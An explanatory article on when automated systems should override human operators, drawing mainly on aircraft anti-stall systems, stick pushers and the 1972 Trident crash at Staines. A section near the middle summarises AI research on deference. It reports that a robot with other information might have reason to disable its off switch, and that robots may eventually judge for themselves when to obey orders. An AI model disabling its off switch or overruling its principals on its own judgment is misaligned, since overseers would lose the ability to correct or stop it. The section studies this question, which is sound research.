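# When automation should override a human operator: aircraft anti-stall systems and other cases

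## Stalls, operator error and the ways a machine can intervene

In an automatic override, a machine replaces, opposes or blocks its human operator's command. For example, an airliner's flight computer may lower the nose while the pilot is pulling it up, a car may brake while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator, and a hospital's ordering system may reject the dose a doctor has just typed. Engineers build these functions to prevent dangerous mistakes by trained people, but the machine's action can also be a mistake.

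Aircraft anti-stall systems offer unusually good evidence on when automation should override a human operator. Manufacturers have built them in several forms, airlines have flown them for decades, and they have both prevented crashes and caused them. Most stall accidents, which these systems are meant to prevent, are classed as loss of control in flight. The *Airplane Flying Handbook*, published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, identifies loss of control in flight as the leading cause of fatal accidents in American general aviation (roughly, private and other non-airline flying) and in commercial aviation worldwide. The FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017), a circular written mainly for airlines, names pilots' inappropriate reactions to stalls as a recurring cause of these accidents.

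### What a stall is, and why pilots pull the wrong way

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. Engineers usually measure it from the chord line, a straight line between the wing's front and back edges. It is not the same as the angle of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft sinking fast with its nose level has a large angle of attack, because the air reaches the wing from below.

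Lift grows with this angle up to a critical value, typically around 15 degrees. Past that value, the air stops following the upper surface of the wing and lift falls. This loss of lift is called a stall, and it can happen with the engines at full power.

A wing's lift depends on airspeed through the equation L = ½ρV²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient, which rises with the angle of attack until the wing stalls. In steady level flight, lift must equal weight, so if V halves, C must rise fourfold, which the pilot achieves by raising the nose. The stall speed is the speed at which the angle of attack needed reaches the critical angle. The figure in the manual holds only for a given weight and configuration in unaccelerated flight. In a level turn banked at an angle φ, lift must equal the weight divided by cos φ, so the stall speed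 is multiplied by 1/√(cos φ), an increase of 19 per cent at 45 degrees of bank and 41 per cent at 60. The FAA (2022) therefore cautions pilots that the term "stalling speed" can mislead, since a wing can stall at any airspeed, in any attitude and at any power setting.

Every cockpit has an airspeed indicator, but many have no display of the angle of attack. The FAA calls the angle "invisible" to pilots without such an instrument. An anti-stall system usually gets the angle from a sensor on the outside of the aircraft, so it can act on information the pilot does not have. If the sensor sticks, the system acts on a false reading that the pilot may not be able to see.

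Pulling back on the control column raises the nose, which increases the angle of attack. In ordinary flight this produces more lift and the aircraft climbs, so pilots spend their careers pulling back to go up. In a stall, however, it reduces lift and adds drag. The aircraft sinks, so the air meets the wing from further below and the angle of attack increases again.

To recover from a stall, the pilot pushes the controls forward until the angle of attack drops below the critical value and air flows smoothly over the wing again. In the FAA's recovery procedure, only disconnecting the autopilot and automatic throttle comes before this step. The pilot then levels the wings and adjusts engine thrust last, partly because engines slung under the wing can push the nose up when a pilot applies full power at low speed. The aircraft loses height during recovery, probably several thousand feet if an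 airliner stalls near its maximum altitude.

Training used to work against this. Older recovery exercises rewarded pilots for losing little or no altitude and for applying maximum thrust at once. The FAA has dropped those exercises and warns training providers that some pilots may have to unlearn what they were taught.

Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, which feels dangerous close to the ground. The FAA warns student pilots that the natural impulse in a low-altitude stall is to raise the nose abruptly, and that this impulse strengthens as the ground gets nearer. A typical case is the last turn before landing, when the pilot overshoots the line of the runway and tightens the turn with too much rudder. The nose drops, the pilot pulls back to stop it, and the wing stalls too low for the aircraft to recover. The FAA reports that most stall and spin accidents in general aviation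 happen in the traffic pattern, the circuit that aircraft fly around an airport.

Cockpit alarms can conflict. During a stall recovery at low altitude, a terrain warning may sound, and the normal response is to pull up. The FAA tells crews to finish recovering from the stall before climbing away from the ground.

The impulse to pull up is reasonable, because pulling up is how a pilot avoids a hill when the wing isn't stalled. At an angle of attack a few degrees higher, the same movement can destroy the aircraft. This is a large part of the case for giving the job of preventing stalls to a machine that measures the angle.

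### How operators fail

Operators can fail in several ways, and an override designed for one kind of failure can be useless or harmful in another.

In a slip, the mildest kind of operator error, the operator intends the right action but performs a different one. For example, a pilot might reach for the landing gear lever but raise the flaps instead, which can stall the aircraft in slow flight. A warning or a brief block is often enough, because an operator who notices the slip will want to correct it.

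An operator who misdiagnoses a problem may act competently but on a false picture of the situation. An aircraft can shake because it is flying too fast or because it is close to a low-speed stall, and the FAA lists confusing the two among the common errors at high altitude. A pilot who takes the shaking for excess speed will slow down, which brings the stall closer. Pilots can also be misled by spatial disorientation, in which their senses give a false impression of which way is up, and some never realise that anything is wrong. The FAA counts nearly 200 accidents associated with it between 2008 and 2013, more than 70 per cent of them fatal. An operator with a wrong diagnosis will fight an override because the machine appears to be at fault. Sometimes the machine is at fault, and an operator who has spotted a faulty sensor will pull just as hard on the controls as one who is mistaken.

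A startled pilot reacts without diagnosing the problem. The FAA defines startle as an uncontrollable muscle reflex, with a rise in heart rate and blood pressure, that follows a sudden and intense event. It defines surprise separately, as an event that violates a pilot's expectations and can disrupt the thinking needed to deal with it. A startled pilot may pull hard on the controls before forming any intention. A machine that holds the aircraft within limits for a few seconds may be enough, provided its intervention does not startle the pilot again.

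A pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn or a train driver who has collapsed cannot respond to a warning or give a command that the system should defer to. The designer's difficulty is then to distinguish an unconscious operator from one who is just sitting still, and to hand control back if the operator wakes.

An operator who intends harm, by contrast, is alert and skilled, and will use any way around the protection that the designer has left open. Requiring extra force on the controls will not deter someone who wants to crash. Only a limit that the operator cannot override will work, but it will also restrict a well-meaning operator who needs an extreme manoeuvre to save lives.

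The machine usually cannot tell these people apart. An anti-stall computer receives measurements of the aircraft's motion and perhaps the position of the controls, but no information about why the controls are where they are.

### Five degrees of force

Designers can have a machine intervene with more or less force. In rising order the steps are these:

1. Warn. A car chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt. In many aircraft a stick shaker vibrates the control column as a stall approaches. A warning leaves the operator's commands untouched, so it is not yet an override.
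2. Resist. The child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle spins uselessly until an adult presses down while turning. In some aircraft the controls grow heavier as the pilot nears a limit.
3. Act in a way the operator can overpower. Lane-keeping assistance turns a car's steering wheel back towards the middle of the lane, and a driver who grips the wheel can hold it where it was. The aircraft counterpart is the stick pusher, which drives the control column forward before or at the stall.
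4. Refuse. A rev limiter stops an engine from turning faster than its maker allows, however hard the driver presses the accelerator. On some fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, a pilot can hold the stick fully back and the angle of attack will still stop short of the stall.
5. Take over completely. When a smoke detector trips, many lifts ignore the buttons, travel to a set floor and open their doors. Some fighter aircraft fly themselves away from the ground in much the same spirit.

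A refusal blocks one command and leaves the operator in charge of the rest, while a takeover temporarily removes the operator's control.

These steps differ in authority, meaning who prevails when operator and machine command different things. An operator can exceed a soft limit by applying extra force or taking a deliberate extra step, such as typing a reason to get past a drug alert. An operator cannot exceed a hard limit while the system is working normally. Of the two big airliner makers, Boeing became known for soft limits and Airbus for hard ones. According to Aviation Today (1999), Boeing's limits brought warnings and rising control forces, but a pilot facing a mountain could still pull beyond 2.5 g (two and a half times the normal load on the aircraft), and even to 5 g. Airbus's limits did not let the pilot exceed 2.5 g. Ron Rogers, an Airbus A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation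 for the American pilots' union, conceded that pulling more than 3.8 g might damage the structure, but pointed out that hitting the ground would damage it more severely.

One answer to Rogers's argument is that a pilot whose aircraft has a hard limit can pull the stick all the way back at once, without feeling for the edge of the stall, and may get more performance from the aircraft than a cautious pilot would without that limit.

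Hard limits are only guaranteed while the system is working normally. Airbus (2023) states that the protections in its normal flight-control mode survive any single system failure, but that certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. A crew can therefore lose a hard limit in mid-flight, and this tends to happen when they are already dealing with other faults.

The more forcefully a machine intervenes, the more it protects against the operator's errors and the less it protects against its own. An intervention of intermediate force can also leave the operator and the machine working against each other. Conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot contributed to the crash of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, which killed 264 people. The FAA report *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) opens with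 this crash.

### Four possible results

At any moment the operator's action is either dangerous or safe, and the machine either intervenes or does not. That gives four cases, shown here for an anti-stall system.

| | The machine intervenes | The machine stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator's action is dangerous** | Correct override: the pilot pulls towards a stall and the system lowers the nose | Missed activation: the pilot pulls towards a stall, the protection has failed, and the wing stalls |
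| **The operator's action is safe** | False activation: a sensor reads too high and the system lowers the nose of an aircraft in normal flight | Correct restraint: the pilot climbs normally and the system does nothing |

An anti-stall system is right to stay inactive for almost every second of almost every flight. Because real emergencies are so rare, most activations can be false even if the sensor almost never fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crews approach a stall once in 100,000 flights and that a sensor fault triggers the system once in 50,000. Two of every three activations would then be false. Whether the system is still worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which a simple formula can weigh. A false activation may only frighten a pilot who can overpower the system and switch it off, but it may destroy the aircraft if the pilot cannot.

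A system that intervenes at a smaller angle of attack will miss fewer stalls, but it will also interrupt more pilots who are flying close to the limit on purpose, for example to clear a ridge. Even a correct override may not prevent a crash. Lowering the nose is the right response to a stall at 200 feet, but the aircraft may not have enough height to recover.

The table also leaves out how the intervention appears to the operator. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot readily explain. According to De Boer and Dekker's *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), this typically happens when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, gives weak feedback about what it is doing, and its operator does not fully understand it.

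Pilots can also react wrongly to a correct override. Most instructors report that pilots usually pull back against a stick pusher the first time they encounter one, regardless of their classroom training. The FAA wants pilots to practise in a simulator until they let the pusher lower the nose, even at low altitude.

A common principle in automation design is that the human must have final authority over the machine. *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that whether this is correct depends on the context. A pilot may be unconscious and a sensor may be stuck, so neither the human nor the machine should always have final authority. Designers must therefore decide case by case when the machine's action would leave people safer than the operator's.

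## When the machine should have the last word

A short formula shows when an override prevents more harm than it causes.

### A threshold for overriding

Suppose a system has just triggered. Let p be the chance that the operator is wrong, H the harm if a wrong action stands, and F the harm if the machine overrides a right action. If the machine stays out, the expected harm is pH. If it overrides, the expected harm is (1 − p)F. Overriding is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

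p > F/(F + H)

If an uncorrected mistake does as much harm as a false activation, the machine should override whenever the operator is more likely to be wrong than right. If the mistake does nine times as much harm, the machine should override whenever the chance that the operator is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. The machine can then be worth having even if most of its activations are false.

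The formula assumes that a correct override prevents all of H. If the override would often come too late, H should include only the harm it can still prevent.

Nobody can measure p directly, but Bayes' rule gives it from three rates. Let r be the number of dangerous errors per flight, d the share of those errors that the system detects, and f the number of false triggers per flight. Then:

p = dr/(dr + f)

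In an invented example, crews make one dangerous error per million flights, the system detects 99 per cent of them, and H is nine times F. Over ten million flights, crews will make ten dangerous errors on average, and the system will detect 9.9 of them. If it also triggers falsely once in those flights, p is 9.9/10.9, or about 91 per cent. That is far above the 10 per cent threshold, so the machine should override.

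Now suppose the system triggers falsely once per hundred thousand flights. Ten million flights would then produce 100 false triggers, and p would drop to 9.9/109.9, or about 9 per cent. This is just under the threshold, so the override would do slightly more harm than good.

The detection rate has much less effect on p. If the first system caught only half of the dangerous errors, p would still be 83 per cent, although the system would prevent only about half as many accidents. Because dangerous errors are so rare, a designer who wants to justify an override mainly needs to make false triggers even rarer. One way is to compare several sensors and keep the override from acting when they disagree. MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX, could not do this because it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

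Many operators notice and correct their own mistakes. If half of them would have recovered unaided, leaving the mistake alone does only half as much harm on average, and the threshold rises from 10 to 18 per cent. If 99 in 100 would have recovered, it rises to 92 per cent, and even the system with very few false triggers does not reach it. A designer can reduce this problem by delaying the trigger until most operators who were going to recover have done so. The fighter-aircraft system Auto GCAS, for example, is designed to act at the last moment. The delay leaves less margin for the machine's own recovery.

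Letting the operator easily cancel a false activation reduces F instead. If operators cancel nine in ten false activations before they cause harm, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent, and the system with frequent false triggers becomes worth having.

| Invented case | Threshold | Rare false triggers (p ≈ 91%) | Frequent false triggers (p ≈ 9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 10% | Override | Stay out |
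| Half of mistaken operators would recover unaided | 18% | Override | Stay out |
| 99 in 100 mistaken operators would recover unaided | 92% | Stay out | Stay out |
| Operators cancel nine in ten false activations | 1% | Override | Override |

The last row assumes that operators cancel only false activations, but a pilot who misreads the situation will also cancel correct ones. If pilots cancel correct activations as often as false ones, the threshold goes back to 10 per cent, and the override prevents only a tenth of the accidents it otherwise would. Making an override easy to cancel therefore helps only if operators can tell when the machine is wrong.

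### Acting when there is no time to decide

A designer worried about false activations could settle for a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan used probability theory to compare warnings with automatic action. In one of their cases, the vehicle ahead slows sharply and the driver does not brake. If the computer is designed to brake automatically, the chance of preventing the accident is the probability that it recognises the danger multiplied by the probability that it detects the driver's inaction. If it only sounds a warning, that result must also be multiplied by the probability that the driver responds.

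If the computer performs each of its two tasks correctly 99 per cent of the time, an invented figure, automatic braking would prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. If drivers respond properly to four warnings in five, a warning would prevent 78 per cent. Since drivers can at best respond properly to every warning, a warning can never prevent more accidents than automatic action.

In this model, false warnings and false emergency stops are equally frequent, but their consequences differ. A false warning is annoying and may teach the driver to distrust the system, while a false emergency stop may get the car hit from behind. Waiting for more information can reduce false triggers, but it makes a warning less useful because the driver has less time to react. Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that safety may sometimes require the machine to take authority without asking. It doesn't follow that every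 such system is worthwhile, because the harm from false activations still has to pass the threshold test.

The case for automatic action is strongest when the operator has only a second or two. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes his mathematical model of one such situation, an engine failure while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The standard rule uses a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. If the engine fails below V1, the pilot should reject the take-off and stop. At or above V1, the pilot should take off on the remaining engine power and make an emergency landing.

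The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to close the throttles. In an example from Code7700 (2019), a website for pilots, starting to stop two seconds after V1 adds 500 feet to the distance and takes the aircraft off the runway. The training text *Rejected Takeoff (OGHFA SE)* cites an analysis by the FAA and industry of 74 rejected take-offs that ended in overruns. In a number of them, the crew were unsure whether the aircraft could fly, or could not identify bangs and vibrations that analysts later attributed to engine trouble.

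Inagaki's model allows for errors by both parties. The sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, or can fail to reach any conclusion in time. Wrong and late decisions carry different costs. By comparing the expected losses, Inagaki found that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide:

- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
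- Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed.
- At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

A pilot who hesitates at low speed during takeoff can still stop, but near V1, the takeoff decision speed, the same hesitation may use up the runway needed for stopping. A computer with an imperfect sensor can therefore do better than a pilot who makes the right decision too late. This result depends on the penalties and error rates used in the model, and no airliner is required to follow it.

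When an engine fails during takeoff, the usual alert indicates the failure, and the pilot must work out whether to stop (before V1) or go (after it). Pilots can get this wrong under pressure. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that a display reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better than a conventional one. But according to Inagaki, the new display alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass between the human and the computer.

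Operators may resist such a transfer even when it makes them safer. Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments in which the computer never made a mistake. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept a system that blocked a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but dislike being stopped by one from doing what they want. An anti-stall system stops the operator in this way when it prevents a pilot from raising the nose.

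### Billings's case for the pilot in command

Billings (1991) took the opposite position in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, arguing that pilots must remain in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. To command an aircraft, they must take an active part in flying it and know what its automation is doing, so the automation has to be predictable and easy to monitor.

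This principle rules out hard limits, and it may also rule out overrides that the pilot can cancel. Inagaki applies it to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Inagaki counts level 6 and above as breaches of the principle.

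One reason for the principle is that designers cannot foresee every situation. In a presentation on automation, the FAA (2020) asked how anyone could automate the ways pilots make flights safer without knowing all of them. For example, a pilot who has passed V1 should normally continue the take-off, but may still stop after concluding that the aircraft is unsafe to fly. A computer that monitors only the engines cannot make that judgment and would treat the pilot's decision to stop as an error.

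The threshold formula also has this weakness. A designer estimates p from known errors and sensor faults. In a situation nobody foresaw, an unusual action is more likely to be right than those estimates imply, so the machine will override too readily.

Some errors are much easier to recognise. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, received a terrain warning and immediately began an escape climb. They forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft, and the plane hit the ground. Inagaki argues that a system that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, because it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust at the same time. Here p is close to 1 and F is close to zero, and the override would help the pilots do what they were trying to do.

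Billings's other reason concerns responsibility. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett's point that under American rules the pilot in command is legally responsible for the flight, however much automation is in use. If a computer can overrule that pilot, the pilot may have to answer for an outcome he or she could not change. The FAA presentation concluded that the design must let the pilot intervene if the pilot is responsible for safety, and that otherwise someone must establish who is responsible.

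Inagaki and Sheridan reply that full authority can also leave an operator with responsibility but no control. If an emergency allows too little time for anyone to respond, it makes little sense to blame the operator just because the designers left every decision to a human. Operators are also likely to be busiest when they most need help, and may be too occupied to ask a machine to take over.

Experiments on who should start the automation have given mixed results. Inagaki reviews several in which participants handled multiple tasks at once. Tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on when they should have, and automatic activation seemed to work better when the workload changed suddenly. In another experiment, participants managed one of their tasks more efficiently if they chose when to use the automation. These studies tested how people share work with a machine, not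 overrides of dangerous commands, so they only partly support Billings's critics.

His principle is most convincing when the pilot has time to think and has information that the machine lacks, and much weaker when the pilot has one second to act and the machine has a reliable measurement of the danger.

### What Embraer's automatic take-off leaves to the pilot

The Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer has automated part of the take-off without taking authority away from the pilot. Brazil's civil aviation regulator, ANAC, certified the system for the E195-E2 airliner in November 2026. The system controls pitch and bank during take-off and the initial climb once the pilots have advanced the thrust levers, according to AVweb's *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*. The pilots keep the aircraft straight on the runway.

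FlightGlobal's *Embraer underlines safety aspects of automatic rotation and take-off system*, written before the approval, describes the procedure. The crew arms the system, engages the autopilot and automatic throttle, and makes the usual spoken calls as the aircraft accelerates. At the call of "rotate", a pilot would normally pull back to raise the nose, but with this system the aircraft raises it automatically. Luís Carlos Affonso, a senior Embraer engineer who has flown the system, said, "If you try to rotate it, the system will disengage." It also disengages after a single failure and returns control to the pilot. Affonso told Prisco (2024), in *Automatic takeoffs are coming for passenger jets*, that pilots keep their hands on the controls throughout and that the normal autopilot takes over at 200 feet.

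The system therefore performs a manoeuvre for the pilot without overruling the pilot's decisions. Affonso describes the standard procedures as unchanged, which implies that the crew still decides whether to reject the take-off. This is almost the reverse of Inagaki's model, in which the computer would sometimes make that decision near V1. Embraer instead automated the physical manoeuvre, which a computer can repeat very consistently.

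Easy cancellation has a drawback here too, since a pilot who pulls back out of habit will switch off a system that is working correctly. The system can also make errors, such as raising the nose at slightly the wrong speed. According to UA.News' *Brazil certifies automatic takeoff system for Embraer E195-E2* (2026), the FAA has proposed that such errors may lengthen the take-off by no more than 1 per cent beyond the flight manual figure with both engines running, and not at all after an engine failure. So far only Embraer claims that the system makes take-offs safer, and the system has no record in airline service to support the claim.

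### Two mathematical models of deference

AI researchers have also studied, more abstractly, when a machine that is trying to help a human should let that human overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action whose value to a human, U, is unknown to the robot and may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which has a value of zero), or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

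Their first theorem assumes a perfectly rational human, who allows the action only when it is not harmful. Waiting is then never worse than the other choices, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. As an invented example, suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human will block the action if it is bad.

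If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 40 per cent. If the robot had calculated a 95 per cent chance that the action was good, it should wait only for a human who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. When good and bad outcomes are equally large, as here, the robot should defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

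A robot that is certain how much its action is worth to the human has nothing to learn from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot should let the human decide whether to switch it off only if the human is perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

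They also derive a formula for a human who makes some random errors. Assume that the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is its slope. The average slope, E[π′(U)], measures how closely the human's choices follow the true value of the action. Pr(C) is the chance that the human reverses the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is uncertain and the human has good judgement, and less when the robot has strong evidence and the human often overrules it. If the average slope is negative, the human tends to block better actions more often, and the robot should not wait.

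In this model, the human's random errors are most common when little is at stake. A pilot who pulls back in a stall errs in a predictable direction when the stakes are very high, so the model describes that pilot poorly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of human irrationality and any set of beliefs the robot might hold, and found that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

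A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain, but an underconfident robot achieves little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct. In their model, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources might have a reason to disable its off switch, gather more information and then decide for itself.

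*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot does not know what the human values, but each order gives it some evidence. It can obey every order, or it can estimate the human's preferences and choose the action that best fits them. The paper calls the average extra value of the second approach over obedience the autonomy advantage.

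"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if the robot's model is correct, the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. After enough orders, it follows the human only when the order is the best action available. The robot eventually gains more from disobeying an erratic human than a sensible one, but it learns more slowly, because an erratic human's orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

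These results depend on the robot's model including everything the human cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a fully obedient robot. An anti-stall computer without terrain data is similarly missing something the pilot cares about.

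Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience. They also tested a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each order taken alone, whether it would have chosen the same action using its model. Some set of preferences nearly always fits a single order, so with a good model the robot's choice should almost always match the order. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and did not harm the others.

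## The stick pusher

On 22 October 1963 a BAC One-Eleven, a new British jet airliner, crashed in Wiltshire during a stall test. It had a T-tail, with the tailplane mounted on top of the fin. The tailplane carries the elevators, the hinged surfaces that raise and lower the nose. When the pilots took the aircraft too far past the critical angle of attack, it entered a deep stall. Turbulent air from the stalled wing flowed over the tail and made the elevators ineffective, so pushing the controls forward no longer lowered the nose.

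On such an aircraft a warning may not be enough, because the elevators may have stopped working by the time the pilot responds. The manufacturer put a combined stick shaker and stick pusher in every production One-Eleven. The crash also led to a new design requirement that the pilot be able to recognise a stall and recover from it. An airliner whose own handling does not meet this requirement can still be acceptable if it has a pusher.

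Older aircraft shook noticeably as a stall approached and then dropped their noses. The AAIB's *Report of the Public Inquiry* (1973), into a later British crash, explains that designers lost most of this behaviour in the search for aerodynamic efficiency. On the Hawker Siddeley Trident, another jet of the period, the nose dropped slightly at the stall but quickly began to rise. The shaker and pusher imitated the lost shaking and nose drop. Pilots know that an artificial warning can be false, unlike the natural one, which was part of the stall itself.

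Regulators have disagreed about which aircraft need a pusher. European authorities routinely required one on airliners with no reputation for deep stalls, such as the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, although other regulators thought it unnecessary.

### From the sensor to the control column

Vanes or probes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, and the pusher's computer compares that angle with a critical value that depends on the position of the flaps and other movable parts of the wing. The Trident's system acted at a smaller angle when the nose was rising faster, so that the aircraft would not pass the limit before the push took effect.

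The shaker operates first. On the Trident it started several degrees below the stalling angle, and the pusher followed just before the stall. On the Bombardier Q400, a newer aircraft with turboprop engines, the pusher operates only after the wing has stalled. *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the Q400's thresholds for one flight. With no allowance for ice, the shaker would start at 11.9 degrees and the pusher at 17.5, while the wing reached its maximum lift at about 13.

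The Trident's pusher was a compressed-air ram that shoved both control columns forward. The Q400's pusher moves the elevators to two degrees nose-down, which also moves the columns. It normally keeps pushing until the angle of attack falls below the shaker's threshold, but it has limits based on the aircraft's bank, pitch, load and height above the ground. A limit on height makes sense because a false push just after take-off or just before landing could put the aircraft into the ground before the pilot reacted. However, it also means the pusher may not act in a real stall at that height.

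Hawker Siddeley gave the Trident a check against faulty sensors. Either of its two probes could set off the shaker, but both had to show a critical angle before the pusher would operate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each probe reads falsely high on one flight in 10,000, independently of the other. The shaker will then give a false warning about once in 5,000 flights, and the pusher will make a false push once in 100 million. But one probe stuck at a low reading will disable the pusher, and a cause that affects both probes together, such as ice, makes false pushes much more likely than if the faults were independent.

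Pilots can override a pusher by force or switch it off. On the Q400, a pilot must pull with 80 pounds of force to start moving the column against the push, and 66 pounds to hold it there. A Bombardier engineer told the NTSB that the push was meant to be strong enough to get a pilot's attention, but not too strong to override if the system failed. The Q400 also has a shutoff switch at the top of the instrument panel. The Trident had an override lever between the pilots, and crews called pulling it "dumping" the system.

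In the Trident's early years, BEA (British European Airways) crews had instructions to pull this lever if they suspected a false shaker warning. Pulling it also disabled the pusher. A 1966 modification added indicators showing which side of the shaker system had operated, so crews could disconnect the faulty side and keep the pusher.

### The Trident at Staines

On 18 June 1972 a BEA Trident took off from Heathrow for Brussels and crashed in a field near Staines, 150 seconds after beginning its take-off run. All 118 people on board died.

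The front edge of the Trident's wing had movable sections called droops, which allowed the aircraft to fly slowly without stalling. The crew were supposed to leave them extended until the aircraft reached 225 knots. Someone moved the lever to retract them 114 seconds after the start of the takeoff run. The aircraft was then turning in cloud at 1,772 feet, and its speed of 162 knots was already too low.

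Nobody knows who moved the lever, because the Trident had no cockpit voice recorder. The captain had severe heart disease, and a tear in the lining of a coronary artery had begun to bleed in the two hours before he died. The inquiry thought pain had impaired his judgement. Its "least unlikely" explanation was that he had mistaken the droop lever for the flap lever beside it.

Retracting the droops raised the stall speed by about 30 knots. An angle of attack that had been safe a moment earlier was now close to a stall, although the aircraft's speed and attitude had barely changed. The AAIB report reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders:

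| Seconds from start of take-off run | Event |
|---|---|
| 114 | Someone selects the droops up |
| 116 | First push; the autopilot disconnects and the nose drops |
| 124 | Second push |
| 127 | Third push |
| 128 | Someone pulls the override lever; the nose rises rapidly |
| 150 | The aircraft hits the ground in a deep stall |

Each push reduced the angle of attack and then stopped, as intended. But the elevator trim, which sets where the column rests when nobody holds it, stayed where the autopilot had left it, and the angle increased again. The pusher performed only the first step of a recovery, and the pilots had to complete it.

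Hawker Siddeley calculated that the crew could have recovered by extending the droops again before they dumped the system, or by holding the column forward after a push. They could also have let the pusher keep working until the aircraft reached 200 knots. The inquiry accepted that this method was technically possible but thought no crew would ever use it. It would have meant sitting through repeated pushes, in cloud and near the ground, without knowing the reason.

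The crew did not know why the control column had moved, because the speed looked safe to them and the attitude looked normal. Warning lights had come on, including one for the droops. Mr Justice Lane led the inquiry with two assessors, according to Hansard (1973), the record of the British Parliament. When the inquiry team tried the same situation in a simulator, the pilot at the controls also missed the lights, even though the team knew what was about to happen. The pilot was focused on the airspeed, the attitude and the startling movement of the column.

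BEA's training had also taught crews that the shaker always came first, and implied that they would have ample time before the push. But when the droops retract too early, the two come about half a second apart. BEA had not taught its pilots about this kind of stall, and the inquiry heard that no airline in the world taught it. The inquiry concluded that, given what the crew knew, "the decision to dump was inevitable."

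### Did earlier false alarms make the crew distrust the pusher?

The pusher had given BEA's pilots little cause for distrust. The AAIB report lists ten known pushes on BEA's Tridents between 1965 and 1973, two of them on the ground. Of the eight in flight, four were certainly genuine, including the one at Staines, and a fifth very probably was. The other three were false, but two were on a single aircraft in February 1966 and the third came after Staines. No Trident had made a false push in flight for more than six years before the crash.

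The shaker had a worse record. Pilots reported 1.7 shaker incidents per thousand flying hours in 1966 and still reported 0.65 in 1972. Most reports came from captains who thought the warning was false, but some captains were wrong. Two pilots realised only while giving evidence to the inquiry that their warnings had probably been genuine. The inquiry doubted that BEA had done enough to explain why the pusher was more reliable than the shaker, so pilots may have judged both devices by the shaker's record.

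Captain Childs, an experienced Trident captain, gave the strongest evidence that pilots distrusted the pusher. Before flights he used to ask his co-pilots how they would respond to a stall warning. More than half said they would pull the override lever as soon as they felt the shaker, and fewer than a quarter described a stall recovery. He believed they feared that a false push might drive the aircraft into the ground. He reported this to four managers and a government inspector, but the managers who remembered his visit had only a vague memory of what he had said.

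After the crash, BEA asked 21 captains how their co-pilots had reacted to actual stall warnings, and all 21 reported a correct response. Neither survey is very reliable. Childs's co-pilots may have thought he was testing them on a malfunction, and the captains answered after a disaster that had made the correct response obvious.

The inquiry did not blame the crash on general distrust of the stick pusher. It argued persuasively that a crew determined to dump the system at the first sign of trouble would have done so before the third push. This crew waited 12 seconds after the first push and probably lost faith in the system as the pushes continued without any visible cause.

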